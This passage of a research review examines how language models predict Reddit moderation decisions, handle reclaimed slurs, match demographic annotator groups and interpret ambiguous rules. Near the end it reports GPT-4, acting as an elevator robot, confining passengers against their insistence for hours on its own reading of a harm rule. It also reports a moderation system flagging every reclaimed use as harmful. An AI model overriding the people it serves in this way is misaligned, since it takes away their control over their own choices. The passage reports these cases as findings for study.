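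The results for r/fantasyfootball fit that explanation. Kim and colleagues report results for individual subreddits as F1 scores, which combine the share of removed comments a system catches with the share of its removals that are correct. ChatGPT scored 0.32 when given the subreddit's name and 0.48 when given its rules, while BERT scored 0.82 after training on the subreddit's removals. A system that answered "removed" every time would score about 0.67 on evenly split data, so ChatGPT must have let many of the removed comments through. Only someone who knows the forum would see a request for advice about a team as misconduct.

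A network can predict moderators' decisions without reading comments the way they do. The word "mod" was a strong sign of removal in many subreddits, where people often use it to complain about moderators. Kim and colleagues generated 50 comments that mentioned moderators without criticizing them, and 16 of 60 networks marked all 50 for removal. The researchers also report that in 16% of subreddits, moderators had removed over 90% of the comments containing "mod". If that figure comes from their data split evenly between removed and kept comments, it exaggerates the real rate, since moderators normally remove only about 5% of comments. A 90% removal rate in the split data would correspond to a real rate of roughly 32%, which is still high but would mean that moderators left most such comments alone. Moderators did not judge the 50 neutral comments, so it is unclear how often they would have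 disagreed with the networks.

### Cases on which moderators disagree

Moderators don't always agree, so a model may differ from one moderator and agree with another. Alipour and colleagues studied almost 4.3 million logged decisions to remove or approve content, made over five years in a sample of mostly political or controversial subreddits. They counted a case as disputed if at least two moderators took conflicting actions on it, and disputed cases accounted for 13.5% of the actions.

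Many of these disputes began when a bot automatically removed a comment, often because it contained a listed word. One bot removed a comment containing "entrenched" because the word includes "tren", a string listed to enforce a ban on transgender topics. Another removed a comment as racist because it contained "europoor", which a European had used to joke about himself. Human moderators often restored such comments, but in political subreddits they seldom overruled a filter that removed comments containing "idiot", even when the writer was calling himself one.

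To test language models, Alipour and colleagues drew 1,000 cases from each subreddit, half of them disputed, with equal numbers of final removals and final approvals. Each of six models received the comment along with the subreddit's name, description and rules, and had to approve or remove it. The last action in the log counted as the correct answer. The table gives macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two answers. Random guessing scores about 0.5 when the cases are evenly split.

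| Model | Undisputed, humans only | Disputed among humans | Disputed, with a bot involved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.59 |
| Qwen 32B | 0.58 | 0.52 | 0.56 |
| Gemini Flash | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.60 | 0.46 | 0.57 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| Llama 8B | 0.60 | 0.39 | 0.56 |

On cases that divided human moderators, none of the models did much better than guessing. More surprisingly, they scored only about 0.6 even where no moderator had objected. Part of the reason may be that the comment often didn't contain the evidence for the moderators' decision. Nearly 40% of comments entered the logs because moderators were reviewing the whole conversation, and a model given one harmless sentence from a deleted conversation cannot determine why it was deleted.

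Alipour and colleagues estimated the difficulty of a case by how well a smaller language model could predict the final decision from the comment's text. Disputes among humans were harder to predict than undisputed human decisions. They conclude that disputed cases are intrinsically harder and that more capable models may not be enough. Their measurements support the narrower claim that disputed decisions are hard to predict from the comment's text alone. They don't show that a model with the conversation and the user's history would also fail.

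In disputed cases, Llama 70B, the best of the six models, agreed with individual moderators' removals slightly more often than with their approvals. The researchers' estimates imply that it would agree with about 53% of removals and 49% of approvals when a moderator of average experience judges a comment of average difficulty that is on none of the topics the analysis treats separately.

One possible reason is that a removed post usually contains something specific, such as an insult or a forbidden link, that a model can match to a rule. Approving a disputed post often requires knowing why the community accepts something that looks like a violation. In the wiring forum, the reply's wording suggests incivility, but the reason to keep it comes from the forum's history. If this explanation is right, the model has learned the general standard for misconduct but not the local exceptions.

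A bias toward removal would produce the same asymmetry, though. When one moderator removes a comment and another restores it, the model's answer can match only one of them. If it answered "remove" 52% of the time regardless of the comment, it would agree with 52% of removals and 48% of approvals, which is almost what the estimates imply. The asymmetry is therefore weak evidence that the model understands removals better. It is still a practical concern because the bots already err toward removal. Removals made up 95% of their first actions in disputed cases, compared with 31% for humans.

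In 11,587 pairs of conflicting human decisions, the moderator who reversed a colleague had served 51 days longer on average. Llama 70B also agreed slightly more often with experienced moderators. With experience, moderators may come closer to the interpretations an outsider can reach from the text and rules, or experienced moderators may get easier cases.

### Words that a community has reclaimed

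Members of some groups use the slurs aimed at them to express pride or friendship, which linguists call reclaiming. A moderator has to decide whether a word insults someone or expresses belonging, and that often depends on who wrote it. Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, tested how well models make this distinction. They used 300 posts, 100 for each of three slurs: the n-word, the b-word and an anti-gay slur that they call the f-word. At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post.

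The researchers tested four general-purpose models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3, and four systems built to detect harmful content. They measured agreement with the annotators' majority by Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance agreement. Over all the posts, the eight systems scored between −0.10 and 0.30. The systems built for moderation had no general advantage, and one of them, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful. Almost all scores for the n-word were negative. With only 100 posts, chance can easily move kappa by 0.1 in either direction, so slightly negative scores are best read as no agreement beyond chance.

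Chance and Chang then added definitions to the prompt, describing a reclaimed use as one that expresses pride, camaraderie or group identity, and a derogatory use as one that disparages its target. The definitions changed many answers but did not always bring models closer to the community. The F1 score for recognizing reclaimed uses rose by 0.11 to 0.27 for GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and two moderation systems, but fell for Llama 3 and WildChat. The definitions could not steer WildGuard or another moderation system, LlamaGuard 3, because both apply fixed categories of harm.

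Even the improvements don't show that models had learned to tell the two uses apart. About 59% of the posts were reclaimed uses, so a system that labeled every post "reclaimed" would score about 0.74 on this measure. The score of ShieldGemma, a moderation system that estimates the probability of a violation, rose from 0.45 to 0.64 after the researchers added a sentence saying that reclaimed language was allowed. The sentence mostly made ShieldGemma more lenient. Its estimates fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones, and for the n-word the two decreases were nearly equal (0.15 and 0.13).

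The definitions also changed how models justified their answers. Without them, explanations mentioned details such as emojis or playful affection, but models given the definitions repeated their vocabulary whichever answer they gave. The definitions were a recipe in Fish's sense, but supplying them did not make the models much better at finding the features they described in a post.

The annotators had been told to suppose that the writer belonged to the group. The longer prompt also included this instruction, but the short prompt did not, so some of the improvement may have come from information about the writer rather than from the definitions. A moderator who knows the regulars often has that information. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis and colleagues, 2026), theாsource of the labels, found that an older system called Perspective API matched annotators better when the annotators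 imagined an outsider as the writer, except for the b-word.

The annotators' labels are an uncertain standard for judging the models. Chance and colleagues obtained them from 21 people recruited through networks for AI researchers, and do not claim that these people represent their communities. The annotators also disagreed widely. Krippendorff's alpha, another scale on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, was 0.21 for the b-word, 0.15 for the f-word and 0.06 for the n-word. The models did best on the b-word and worst on the n-word, where the annotators agreed least. The poor results for the n-word may therefore reflect the annotators' disagreement as well as the models' failure to capture how Black communities use the word. Interviews with seven annotators suggested that family and personal history affected their readings, so naming the community in a prompt may not be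 enough to determine the right reading.

### Written rules, examples and deliberation

These results bear on policy-as-prompt, a proposal that a platform or forum give its written rules to a language model and let the model apply them. Neumann, Turk and colleagues (July 2026) argued in *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* that this cannot replace what moderators do. Their technical reasons are that instructions in a prompt don't reliably control a model, and that a forum's rules may rank below instructions from the company that built the model.

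Most of Neumann and colleagues' argument concerns how communities govern themselves. Moderators discuss difficult cases, hear appeals and revise their rules as a community changes. Applying the rules also helps volunteers maintain their knowledge of the community. Neumann and colleagues expect that knowledge to fade if a model takes over the work, and they think volunteers may start wording rules so the model interprets them correctly, even if other wording would suit members better. A model also cannot take responsibility for a decision that someone wants to contest. They conclude that models should only assist moderators or supplement their discussions.

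This part of the argument applies however accurate models are. Suppose a model reproduced every past decision in the wiring forum. If members then began to feel that warnings about burning houses had become a way to mock beginners, they would need someone to persuade, and someone would have to decide whether old precedents still held. A model that follows the precedents would keep approving those replies. But the argument still allows a model to handle routine cases, provided that people can appeal and moderators keep making some decisions themselves. Neumann and colleagues present no experiment measuring how quickly expertise would fade.

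A defender of policy-as-prompt can reply that human moderators are inconsistent too, and that a model can be given more than the rules. The figure of one in seven is weaker evidence for the first point than it appears, because so many of the disputes are humans correcting bots. Alipour and colleagues give two breakdowns that are difficult to reconcile. In one, disputes among humans account for 54% of the disputed actions, but in the other, only 8% of disputed sequences begin and end with a human. Open conflict between human moderators would then involve somewhere between 1% and 7% of all actions. Disagreement could be much more common, since the logs show it only when a second moderator looks at a case and acts. A fair comparison would have several moderators judge the same cases independently and then test whether a model differs from them more than they differ from one another.

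The second point has some experimental support. Mazzoni and Failla tested two systems, Jev and Laya, which take text and instructions as language models do but return a choice and a probability instead of writing an answer. For each Reddit comment, the systems chose which of the subreddit's rules it broke, if any. In one condition, they also received the five most similar earlier comments from the same subreddit, with the decisions on them. The possible answers were the same in both conditions, so the examples could not help by narrowing the options. Jev chose the exact rule more often when it had these precedents. Laya improved less consistently, and precedents often changed how readily it found violations without helping it tell violations from acceptable comments.

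Similarity of wording is a crude way to find precedents. For the fuse box reply, it would probably retrieve other comments about burning down houses, whether they were aimed at beginners or old friends. A moderator would choose precedents by the feature that matters for the rule. The results for Jev show that even crudely chosen precedents can help, and better selection might help more.

Three examples are probably too few to convey a community's standards. In *VASTU*, Goyal, Zhan and colleagues (2026) asked models to predict which Reddit comments a community would value, using 75,000 comments from 15 subreddits. Three labelled examples raised GPT-4o's AUC only from 0.58 to 0.60 and did not help two smaller models. With a description of the community and the comment being answered, GPT-4o reached 0.62, while a much smaller model trained on such data reached 0.71 with the same context. Goyal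 and colleagues measured value by upvotes, so their results are more about what members like than about how moderators read a rule. As in the results of Kim and colleagues, training on a community's past judgments worked much better than describing the community in a prompt.

*RuleSafe-VL* (2026) used 2,166 cases based on platforms' published policies to test models that process both images and text. The models often failed to revise a decision when they received context that had been missing, such as the audience and purpose of a post. None of these experiments gave a model the poster's history, so they don't show whether a model could distinguish the wiring forum's blunt electrician from someone who harasses beginners.

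The reply therefore answers only part of the objection. Examples can bring a model closer to moderators' past decisions, and training on many of them works better than putting a few in a prompt, but neither method lets members challenge or change a reading. A forum could let a model decide clear cases and send doubtful ones to moderators. This requires the model's confidence to be lower on the cases it gets wrong. Mazzoni and Failla found Jev's confidence useful for selecting cases for human review in several settings, though it was not consistently well calibrated. They found Laya's less useful. A confident misreading would reach a moderator only if the poster appealed.

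## Which annotators' readings models reproduce

Moderators usually know the forum whose rules they apply, while annotators typically see a post in a long list of items to rate. Developers train models on these ratings, so a model may learn to read posts as the annotators do. Researchers often record annotators' age, gender, race and education, and many have asked which demographic groups a model resembles. In an early example, *Annotators with Attitudes* (2022), Maarten Sap and colleagues examined how annotators' beliefs and identities affect what they label as toxic.

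### Teams of annotators and demographic groups

A team of annotators becomes an interpretive community when shared guidelines and feedback shape how its members read. Suppose a team labels insults, and one post replies to a user's mistake with "Bless your heart". A supervisor explains that the phrase counts as an insult when it follows a mistake. After a few weeks of such corrections, the annotators recognize the insult at once.

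Belonging to a demographic group involves no such training. Two 25-year-old women may have learned to read in very different settings, without anyone correcting them both by the same standard. Members of some groups do learn ways of reading from one another, such as how to interpret reclaimed slurs, but sharing an age or race doesn't show that people have learned to read the same way.

To separate the two influences, researchers could randomly assign annotators from two regions to two teams, train each team under different guidelines, and have everyone label new posts that neither set of guidelines settles. If people agreed more with their teammates than with others from their region, the training would have shaped their reading. The studies below instead compare models with demographic groups, using datasets whose annotators were not divided into teams with different training.

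A weaker test is whether members of a group agree more with one another than with outsiders, as members of an interpretive community should. DICES-350 allows this comparison because all 123 of its annotators rated the safety of the same 350 chatbot conversations. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) reports a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.20 for the whole pool. Within 13 groups defined by age, education, gender or race, alpha ranged from 0.14 for White annotators to 0.25 for Latinx annotators. *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025) also found that demographic attributes predicted these ratings only weakly. On this evidence, the groups are hardly interpretive communities, and neither is the whole pool, even though everyone in it did the same task.

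Ratings of safety or offensiveness reflect opinion as well as interpretation, so a model that matches a group's ratings may reproduce only the group's tolerance for insults, not its way of recognizing them.

### A stand-in annotator for each model

In *The Ghost Annotator*, Lai, Urbinati and colleagues (2026) tried to locate four models among human annotators. The models, post-trained versions of Llama and Qwen with one to eight billion parameters, rated posts from four datasets for hate speech, violence, offensiveness or unacceptability.

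For each post, a model assigned a probability p to every point on the scale. The researchers then scored how badly those probabilities fitted the label that each human had chosen:

score = [(1 − p(chosen label))² + the sum of p² over the other labels] / number of labels.

For example, a model might assign probabilities of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0.1 and 0 to the labels 0 to 4. An annotator who chose 0 would get a score of 0.044, and one who chose 4 would get 0.284. Lai and colleagues made scores from different datasets comparable with conformal prediction, which measures how unusual a prediction is by comparing its score with scores on a separate set of examples.

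The researchers summarized each annotator's scores by their quartiles, the three values below which a quarter, half and three quarters of the scores fall. They represented the model with a similar set of three numbers, the "ghost annotator", calculated only from posts on which the model chose a label that no human had chosen. They then ranked the human annotators by cosine similarity to the ghost, which is highest when two sets of numbers have the same proportions.

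Only one dataset, a collection of Wikipedia discussions and other online comments, had a balanced mix of annotators, so all the ranked annotators come from it. For its ten largest groups, Lai and colleagues calculated the share of members who were among the nearest quarter of all annotators. A share of 25% would mean a group was neither especially near nor far.

| Source of the ghost | Nearest group | Farthest group |
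|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, same dataset | women 30–50, Oceania (35%) | men 18–30, Latin America (20%) |
| Llama-3.2-1B, same dataset | men 30–50, Indian cultural sphere (34%) | men 18–30, Sub-Saharan Africa (13%) |
| Qwen-1.5B, same dataset | men 18–30, Arab culture (29%) | women 18–30, Indian cultural sphere (22%) |
| Qwen-7B, same dataset | women 18–30, Indian cultural sphere (32%) | men 18–30, Sub-Saharan Africa (18%) |
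| All four models, each of the other three datasets | women 30–50, Oceania (28–29%) | men 18–30, Sub-Saharan Africa (21–22%) |

Lai and colleagues emphasize the last row, in which twelve combinations of model and dataset produced the same nearest and farthest groups. They suggest that pretraining text under-represents Sub-Saharan African judgments of what is offensive. But the group of young men from Sub-Saharan Africa has 169 members, so 21% is about 36 people, compared with 42 if there were no difference. Chance alone easily moves such a count by five or six. All twelve combinations also rank the same annotators, so they aren't twelve independent findings. The 13% for Llama-3.2-1B is probably too low to be due to chance, but the rows based on the same dataset differ in which groups are nearest and farthest. The study also tested no base models, so it can't show whether any difference began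 in pretraining.

It is also unclear whether being near the ghost means agreeing with the model. By the published formula, the ghost's numbers measure how far human labels were from the model's answer on posts where nobody agreed with it. Suppose these numbers are 0.20, 0.24 and 0.28. An annotator who usually disagrees with the model might have quartiles of 0.18, 0.22 and 0.27, giving a similarity above 0.99, while one who usually agrees with it might have 0.04, 0.05 and 0.20, giving only 0.86. The annotator who disagrees would rank as nearer. The paper in one place describes the ghost as a way to identify the moderators a model least resembles, yet it treats the groups nearest the ghost as the best aligned.

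The larger models were more confident than the smaller ones when they gave labels that no annotator had chosen. High confidence is therefore poor evidence that any group shares a model's reading. However, three of the datasets had only five or six annotators per post, and a larger sample might have included someone who agreed with the model.

### How pooling hides a group

Omar and colleagues measure agreement more directly, by testing whether a model can replace a human annotator without making a panel much less consistent. They draw a sample of items with three human labels each, replace one label per item with the model's, and calculate alpha before and after. They repeat this process 300 times. The model passes if, in about 95% of the repetitions, it reduces alpha by no more than a tenth of the human disagreement, which is 1 minus alpha.

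Omar and colleagues tested eleven models on DICES-350, using the prompting technique that worked best for each. When they drew panels from the whole pool of annotators, four models passed: OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna and GPT-5.6 Terra, and Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and the smaller Gemma-3-12B. When they drew panels from one group at a time, only Gemma-3-12B passed in all 13 groups. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Terra failed only with Latinx annotators, while GPT-5.6 Luna failed with Latinx annotators and two other groups.

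The pooled test can miss such a failure because only 22 of the 123 annotators are Latinx. About 82% of the labels it compares with the model's come from other people. If a model's agreement with Latinx annotators were 0.05 and its agreement with everyone else 0.20, on a scale like alpha, its agreement with the pool would be roughly

0.18 × 0.05 + 0.82 × 0.20 = 0.17.

That is close to the 0.20 among the humans, so the model would pass with little sign that it barely agreed with one group.

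Pooling can also reject a model that reads exactly as a minority does. Omar and colleagues simulated pools of ten annotators in two groups, each with its own correct answers. A simulated model that followed the larger group passed at high rates. One that followed the smaller group rarely passed when the larger group dominated the pool, even if it made fewer random errors than the humans. (Training on pooled ratings favours the majority in a similar way, as the earlier calculation with 60% of raters showed.)

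The failures among Latinx annotators are still weak evidence that these models have a special difficulty with Latinx readings. They were narrow, and testing 13 overlapping groups gives chance many opportunities. The test is also stricter for groups whose members agree more. Let R be the agreement within a group and S the model's agreement with its members. If the model uses each label about as often as the humans do, replacing one label in three changes alpha by ⅔ × (S − R), because two of the three pairs on the panel now include the model. Apart from sampling error, the model passes when

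S > R − 0.15 × (1 − R).

| Annotators | Agreement within the group (R) | Model agreement needed to pass |
|---|---|---|
| Whole pool | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| Latinx | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| Black | 0.24 | 0.13 |
| White | 0.14 | 0.01 |

A model that had an agreement of 0.10 with every group would pass the test among White annotators but fail it among Latinx and Black annotators. Omar and colleagues recommend using the test only when human agreement is at least 0.2, and eight of the 13 groups fall below that. Gemma-3-12B passed in all of them, but this is less informative than it sounds, because in some groups a model can pass while sharing very little of the annotators' judgment.

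### Naming the reader

If a model's usual reading fits one group poorly, a developer might try demographic prompting, which describes a member of that group in the prompt by attributes such as race, gender or education. This resembles the change of setting that tells a repertoire from a blend, since the text stays the same and only the named reader changes.

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026) tested how 23 models rate the politeness of emails, the intimacy of tweets and the offensiveness of Reddit comments. It compared each model's probabilities for the five possible ratings with the distribution of ratings from each demographic group. For example, four women rated an angry comment about laws on women's bodies. Two chose "not offensive at all", one chose the middle rating and one chose "very offensive". When the prompt described the annotator as a woman, Llama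 70B gave "not offensive at all" a probability of 84%. The model favoured the women's most common answer but reproduced little of their disagreement.

The researchers' similarity score is 1 when the model's ratings have the same spread as the annotators', and it falls by 0.25 if all the model's ratings are one step too high or too low. When the prompt named no reader, the models matched White and college-educated annotators best. The average difference in score between White and Black annotators was 0.089 for base models and 0.047 for post-trained ones. These results are better evidence than the ghost annotators that such differences begin in pretraining, and they suggest that post-training partly reduces them. Groups with fewer annotators have patchier ratings, which are harder to match. When Occhipinti and colleagues corrected for this, the gaps shrank, but the order of the groups mostly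 stayed the same.

Naming a reader in the prompt brought ten of the eleven base models closer, on average, to the groups named. Of the twelve post-trained models, five moved closer, five moved further away and two did not change. In the post-trained models, the prompts slightly improved the match with White annotators and with men but worsened the match with Black annotators by 0.033. Most of the worsening was on offensiveness, where the match fell by 0.074 for Black annotators and 0.087 for Black women. On politeness, the prompts did not worsen the match with any minority group.

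Much of the improvement in match after demographic prompting came from a general shift in the ratings. On a scale from 0 to 1, the models rated the emails' politeness at 0.38 on average, while people rated it at 0.58. Prompts tended to raise the models' ratings, which brought them closer to those of almost any group. But only five of eleven profiles shifted the ratings toward how the named group differed from other people. On offensiveness, by contrast, the prompts usually raised the post-trained models' ratings above the human level. A better match is therefore weak evidence that a model has adopted a group's reading.

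Occhipinti and colleagues conclude that the prompts evoke stereotypes. Their figures also allow a test that excludes the general shift, because subtracting one profile's effect from another's removes whatever the two share and leaves the effect of changing the reader. The table compares these differences with the differences between the real groups' average ratings.

| Task | Change of reader | People | Base models | Post-trained models |
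|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offensiveness | White to Black | +0.070 | +0.075 | +0.106 |
| Offensiveness | White to Asian | +0.015 | +0.039 | +0.036 |
| Offensiveness | man to woman | −0.003 | +0.018 | +0.043 |
| Politeness | White to Black | +0.029 | −0.032 | −0.048 |
| Politeness | White to Asian | −0.026 | −0.007 | −0.022 |
| Politeness | man to woman | −0.004 | +0.002 | −0.011 |
| Intimacy | White to Black | +0.043 | +0.019 | +0.047 |
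| Intimacy | White to Asian | −0.030 | +0.008 | +0.018 |
| Intimacy | man to woman | +0.029 | +0.008 | +0.014 |

The models seem to have some information about the groups. On offensiveness, changing the reader from White to Black shifted the base models' ratings by almost the same amount as the difference between the real groups. The post-trained models exaggerated that difference by half, and they also rated comments as more offensive for a woman than for a man, although men and women gave nearly the same ratings. On politeness, both kinds of model shifted their ratings in the wrong direction for Black readers. Many of the human differences are small enough that another sample of annotators might reverse them, so a mismatch of 0.02 or 0.03 means little. The large errors for gender on offensiveness and for Black readers on politeness fit the stereotype explanation better.

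### Which attributes help

Kamruzzaman, Das and Kim (2026), in *Demographic Prompting at Scale*, found that agreement usually peaked when the prompt described the reader with only one to three attributes. They tested every combination of up to nine attributes on five models with three to twelve billion parameters, and measured agreement with a form of Cohen's kappa that gives partial credit for near misses.

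Including annotators' attributes in the prompt helped most on toxicity, where four of the five models did better with some attributes than with none. Mistral's kappa rose from 0.28 to 0.32 when the prompt gave the annotator's political affiliation and whether the annotator was LGBTQ. On politeness, four of the five models did best with no attributes, and adding race lowered Llama's kappa from 0.35 to 0.25. Using all the attributes together was never best.

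These results probably exaggerate the benefit of short descriptions. The toxicity data include eight attributes, which form 28 pairs and 56 sets of three but only one full set. Even if all combinations worked equally well, the best of the 56 would probably beat the full set by chance. The finding that adding race hurts results on politeness doesn't have this problem, because it comes from comparing one specific prompt with none.

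Race was also the only attribute that sometimes improved agreement on offensiveness, raising Qwen's kappa from 0.21 to 0.26. This seems to conflict with the losses that Occhipinti and colleagues found for Black and Asian annotators on comments from the same collection. The difference may be partly because Kamruzzaman and colleagues measured agreement across all annotators together. They note that most participants in some of their datasets were White, so gains for White annotators could outweigh losses for others. The two studies also used different prompts and mostly different models.

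Prompting with attributes that strongly affected human ratings was no more likely to help the models, and none of 25 correlations between an attribute's effect on people and its benefit to models was statistically significant. Kamruzzaman and colleagues propose instead that prompts work when the subgroups within an attribute respond to the same words in similar ways. This similarity was positive for race (0.25) and LGBTQ status (0.21) in toxicity ratings, where prompts helped. It was strongly negative for gender (−0.63) in sentiment ratings, where gender prompts mostly failed. The researchers argue that no single persona prompt can fit subgroups that respond in opposite ways.

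However, each prompt names one subgroup, such as women, and the model has to match only that subgroup's ratings. A model with a repertoire should gain the most where men and women read differently, because knowing the reader's gender matters there. If prompts help mainly where subgroups respond alike, they may work by moving the model's ratings closer to those of people in general. That pattern counts against the repertoire hypothesis, at least for demographic groups, though it rests on correlations across as few as five attributes per task.

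A model can also predict ratings poorly while following a persona. Xu and colleagues asked models to answer as annotators with given attributes and measured their average error on a five-point scale. The best model overall, Llama 70B, had an error of 0.78 on offensiveness, compared with 0.82 for always guessing the average rating. On politeness, its error was 0.93, worse than the 0.85 from guessing the average. Xu and colleagues found no general gap in accuracy between majority and minority groups, so the losses for Black annotators may depend on the model and the measure.

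Demographic prompting gives the repertoire hypothesis limited support. Changing the reader's demographic group in the prompt changes a model's ratings, sometimes by about the right amount, but the direction of the change is too unreliable to show that the model has learned each group's way of reading. These failures don't refute the hypothesis either, because it concerns interpretive communities, which demographic groups may not be. If White annotators have no shared way of reading chatbot conversations, as their alpha of 0.14 suggests, then even a model that had learned every community's way of reading would have none to apply when a prompt says "White".

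The name of a subreddit is a more promising cue, since it refers to people who apply the same rules to one another's posts, and it brought ChatGPT closer to moderators' decisions. The personas that moved most models toward lay readings of a contract also concerned a difference in training, in that case legal training. For annotators, the comparable cue would be their team. A researcher could show a model some labels from one of two separately trained teams and ask it to predict that team's labels on posts that the guidelines don't settle. If the model succeeded with both teams, that would show that a model can learn a community's reading from its judgments. To show that the model had already learned that reading in pretraining, the researcher would need a team whose work was in the training text.

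## Predicting how a model will read an ambiguous instruction

People who give a model an ambiguous instruction usually care more about what it will do than about which community's reading its own resembles. Calculating the probability of each reading with the mixture formula requires knowing how much weight each community has in that context, which nobody has measured. Predictions therefore have to be based on how models have read similar instructions or on tests of the instruction itself.

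An example from He and colleagues shows why it would be useful to predict how a model will read an instruction. GPT-4 operates an elevator under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. During a lockdown against a deadly virus, a couple insists on going to the lobby. GPT-4 chooses to keep the doors closed and not move. It gives the same answer after eight hours and after sixteen, when one passenger is crying, though the researchers report that it eventually releases them. GPT-4 counts possible infection outside as harm and judges it worse than confinement. Someone who wrote the rule to stop robots from hurting people might not have expected that reading.

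### Default leanings

To find out whether models have general tendencies of this kind, He and colleagues asked five models to judge whether a chatbot's responses complied with 56 rules. The five were post-trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 27 to 70 billion parameters. The rules came from the constitution Anthropic published for its model Claude in May 2023, which listed principles for choosing between two responses. The researchers turned each principle into a requirement, such as "Your response must minimize existential risks for humanity." The responses came from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with ChatGPT.

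They also wrote 12 interpretive strategies that a prompt could tell a judge to use. "Narrow" means applying the rule exactly as written, using dictionary meanings and not guessing at its purpose. "Broad" means serving the rule's purpose, even where that requires departing from the literal text. They adapted the other ten from interpretive canons (principles for reading legal texts) in a 2012 book by Antonin Scalia and Bryan Garner. Under "Omitted Case", for example, a rule doesn't cover anything that its text neither states nor reasonably implies. Under "Surplus Meaning", the judge assumes that every word adds something.

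To measure a model's default leaning, the researchers had it judge each response under Narrow, under Broad and with no strategy. They kept the responses on which Narrow and Broad led to opposite verdicts, and checked which of the two matched the model's verdict with no strategy. If that verdict matches Broad on 130 of 200 such responses and Narrow on the other 70, the model's leaning is (130 − 70)/200, or +0.30, on a scale from −1 (always Narrow) to +1 (always Broad). Someone who always predicted the Broad verdict for this model would be right on 65% of these responses.

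All five models leaned toward Broad on average, but the leaning varied in strength by model and also depended on the rule. Broad readings entirely dominated for the rule on existential risks and the one on supporting life, liberty and personal security. Most models leaned toward Narrow on a rule against toxicity, racism, sexism and other harm, and on one against offending non-Western cultural traditions.

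"Broad" in this experiment means guided by purpose, which can make a rule cover less, as when a ban on dogs is read by its purpose and so allows guide dogs. The result therefore seems to conflict with that of Nunes and colleagues, in which newer models gave the wording of house rules about twice as much weight as their purpose. The kind of rule probably explains the difference. "No dogs" settles most cases by its wording, but the meaning of the word "liberty" does little to settle whether a reply about spreadsheets encourages it, so a model has little except the purpose to go on. A preference for wording or purpose measured on one kind of rule is therefore a poor guide to how the same model will read another kind.

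### Measuring disagreement

Judgment entropy measures how far readers of the same case disagree. If a share p of them find that a response complies with a rule, the entropy in bits is

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The entropy of the judges' answers is zero when they all agree and 1 bit when they split evenly between two answers. Among five judges, a 4–1 split gives 0.72 bits and a 3–2 split gives 0.97.

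On 20 of the 56 rules, at least one of the five models dissented in more than half of the conversations. The models disagreed most about a rule that a response must "clearly recognize a right to universal equality", fair treatment and protection against discrimination. For that rule, at least one model dissented in 94% of conversations, and the average entropy was 0.81 bits. Those two figures imply that the models split 3–2 in about 53% of conversations and 4–1 in about 41%. Two models picked at random would agree about 52% of the time, so knowing one model's verdict would barely help predict another's.

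Testing a single model would not have shown this. When He and colleagues had Qwen2.5, one of the five models, judge responses under all 12 strategies, the equality rule was the most stable of the 56 rules, with an entropy of at most 0.03 bits. Telling Qwen2.5 to read the rule literally rather than by its purpose barely changed its verdicts.

The models may have disagreed about whether the rule applied at all, which the 12 strategies do little to settle. If a user asks for a pancake recipe and gets it, a model could rate the recipe as breaking the equality rule because it doesn't recognize any right, or as complying because it doesn't deny one. The researchers didn't test this explanation, but they point out that training on such principles includes no explicit check that a principle applies to the situation. If the explanation is right, stating when the rule applies would make models more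 predictable than any instruction to read it literally or according to its purpose.

### What happens when the prompt names a strategy

He and colleagues next gave all five models the same strategy, to see whether the models would agree more often. They used 5,000 conversations and the five rules that had caused the most disagreement. The table gives the average entropy in bits for some of the strategies.

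| Strategy in the prompt | Few assumptions about the user | Equality | Caution | Humanity's benefit | Human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.59 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.64 |
| Narrow | 0.47 | 0.79 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Broad | 0.40 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.68 | 0.66 |
| Surplus Meaning | 0.47 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.45 |
| Omitted Case | 0.41 | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.71 | 0.67 |

Naming a strategy lowered the entropy in 55 of the 60 combinations of 12 strategies and five rules, left it unchanged in two and raised it slightly in three. Much disagreement usually remained. No strategy brought the equality rule below 0.55 bits, which is still high for five judges.

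It is less clear that the models agreed more because they applied the strategy. One canon gives specific instructions priority over general ones. The rule about assumptions contains only one instruction, so the canon does not apply to it, yet naming the canon lowered the entropy from 0.59 to 0.46. The prompts that named a strategy also told the models that many rules contain ambiguities, which the basic prompt did not. Some of the added agreement may therefore come from the longer prompt, which could have pushed all five models toward the same answer. A control prompt of similar length that names no strategy would show how much.

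A strategy can also lower average disagreement while creating new disagreement. For the rule about humanity's benefit, every strategy lowered the average, but He and colleagues found that only Surplus Meaning reduced existing disagreement by more than it disturbed existing agreement. The average could still fall under the other strategies because the models already disagreed in 86% of these conversations. If a strategy lowered entropy by 0.1 bits in those conversations and raised it by 0.3 bits in the other 14%, the average would fall by about 0.04 bits, even though the cases that were easiest to predict had become harder.

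### Whether fewer strategies mean less disagreement

He and colleagues also argue that restricting interpreters to a smaller set of strategies cannot raise entropy, because the set of possible interpretations shrinks. This is not always true. Suppose a response complies under nine of ten permitted strategies but not under the tenth. The entropy is 0.47 bits. If a developer then permits only the tenth strategy and one of the other nine, the entropy rises to 1 bit.

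The claim does hold on average if the developer chooses the smaller set at random. Of the 45 possible pairs from the ten strategies, nine include the dissenting one. Those nine pairs have an entropy of 1 bit and the other 36 have zero, so the average is 0.2 bits, less than the original 0.47. But developers and courts are likely to keep the best-known strategies instead, and literal and purposive reading are both well known partly because they so often conflict.

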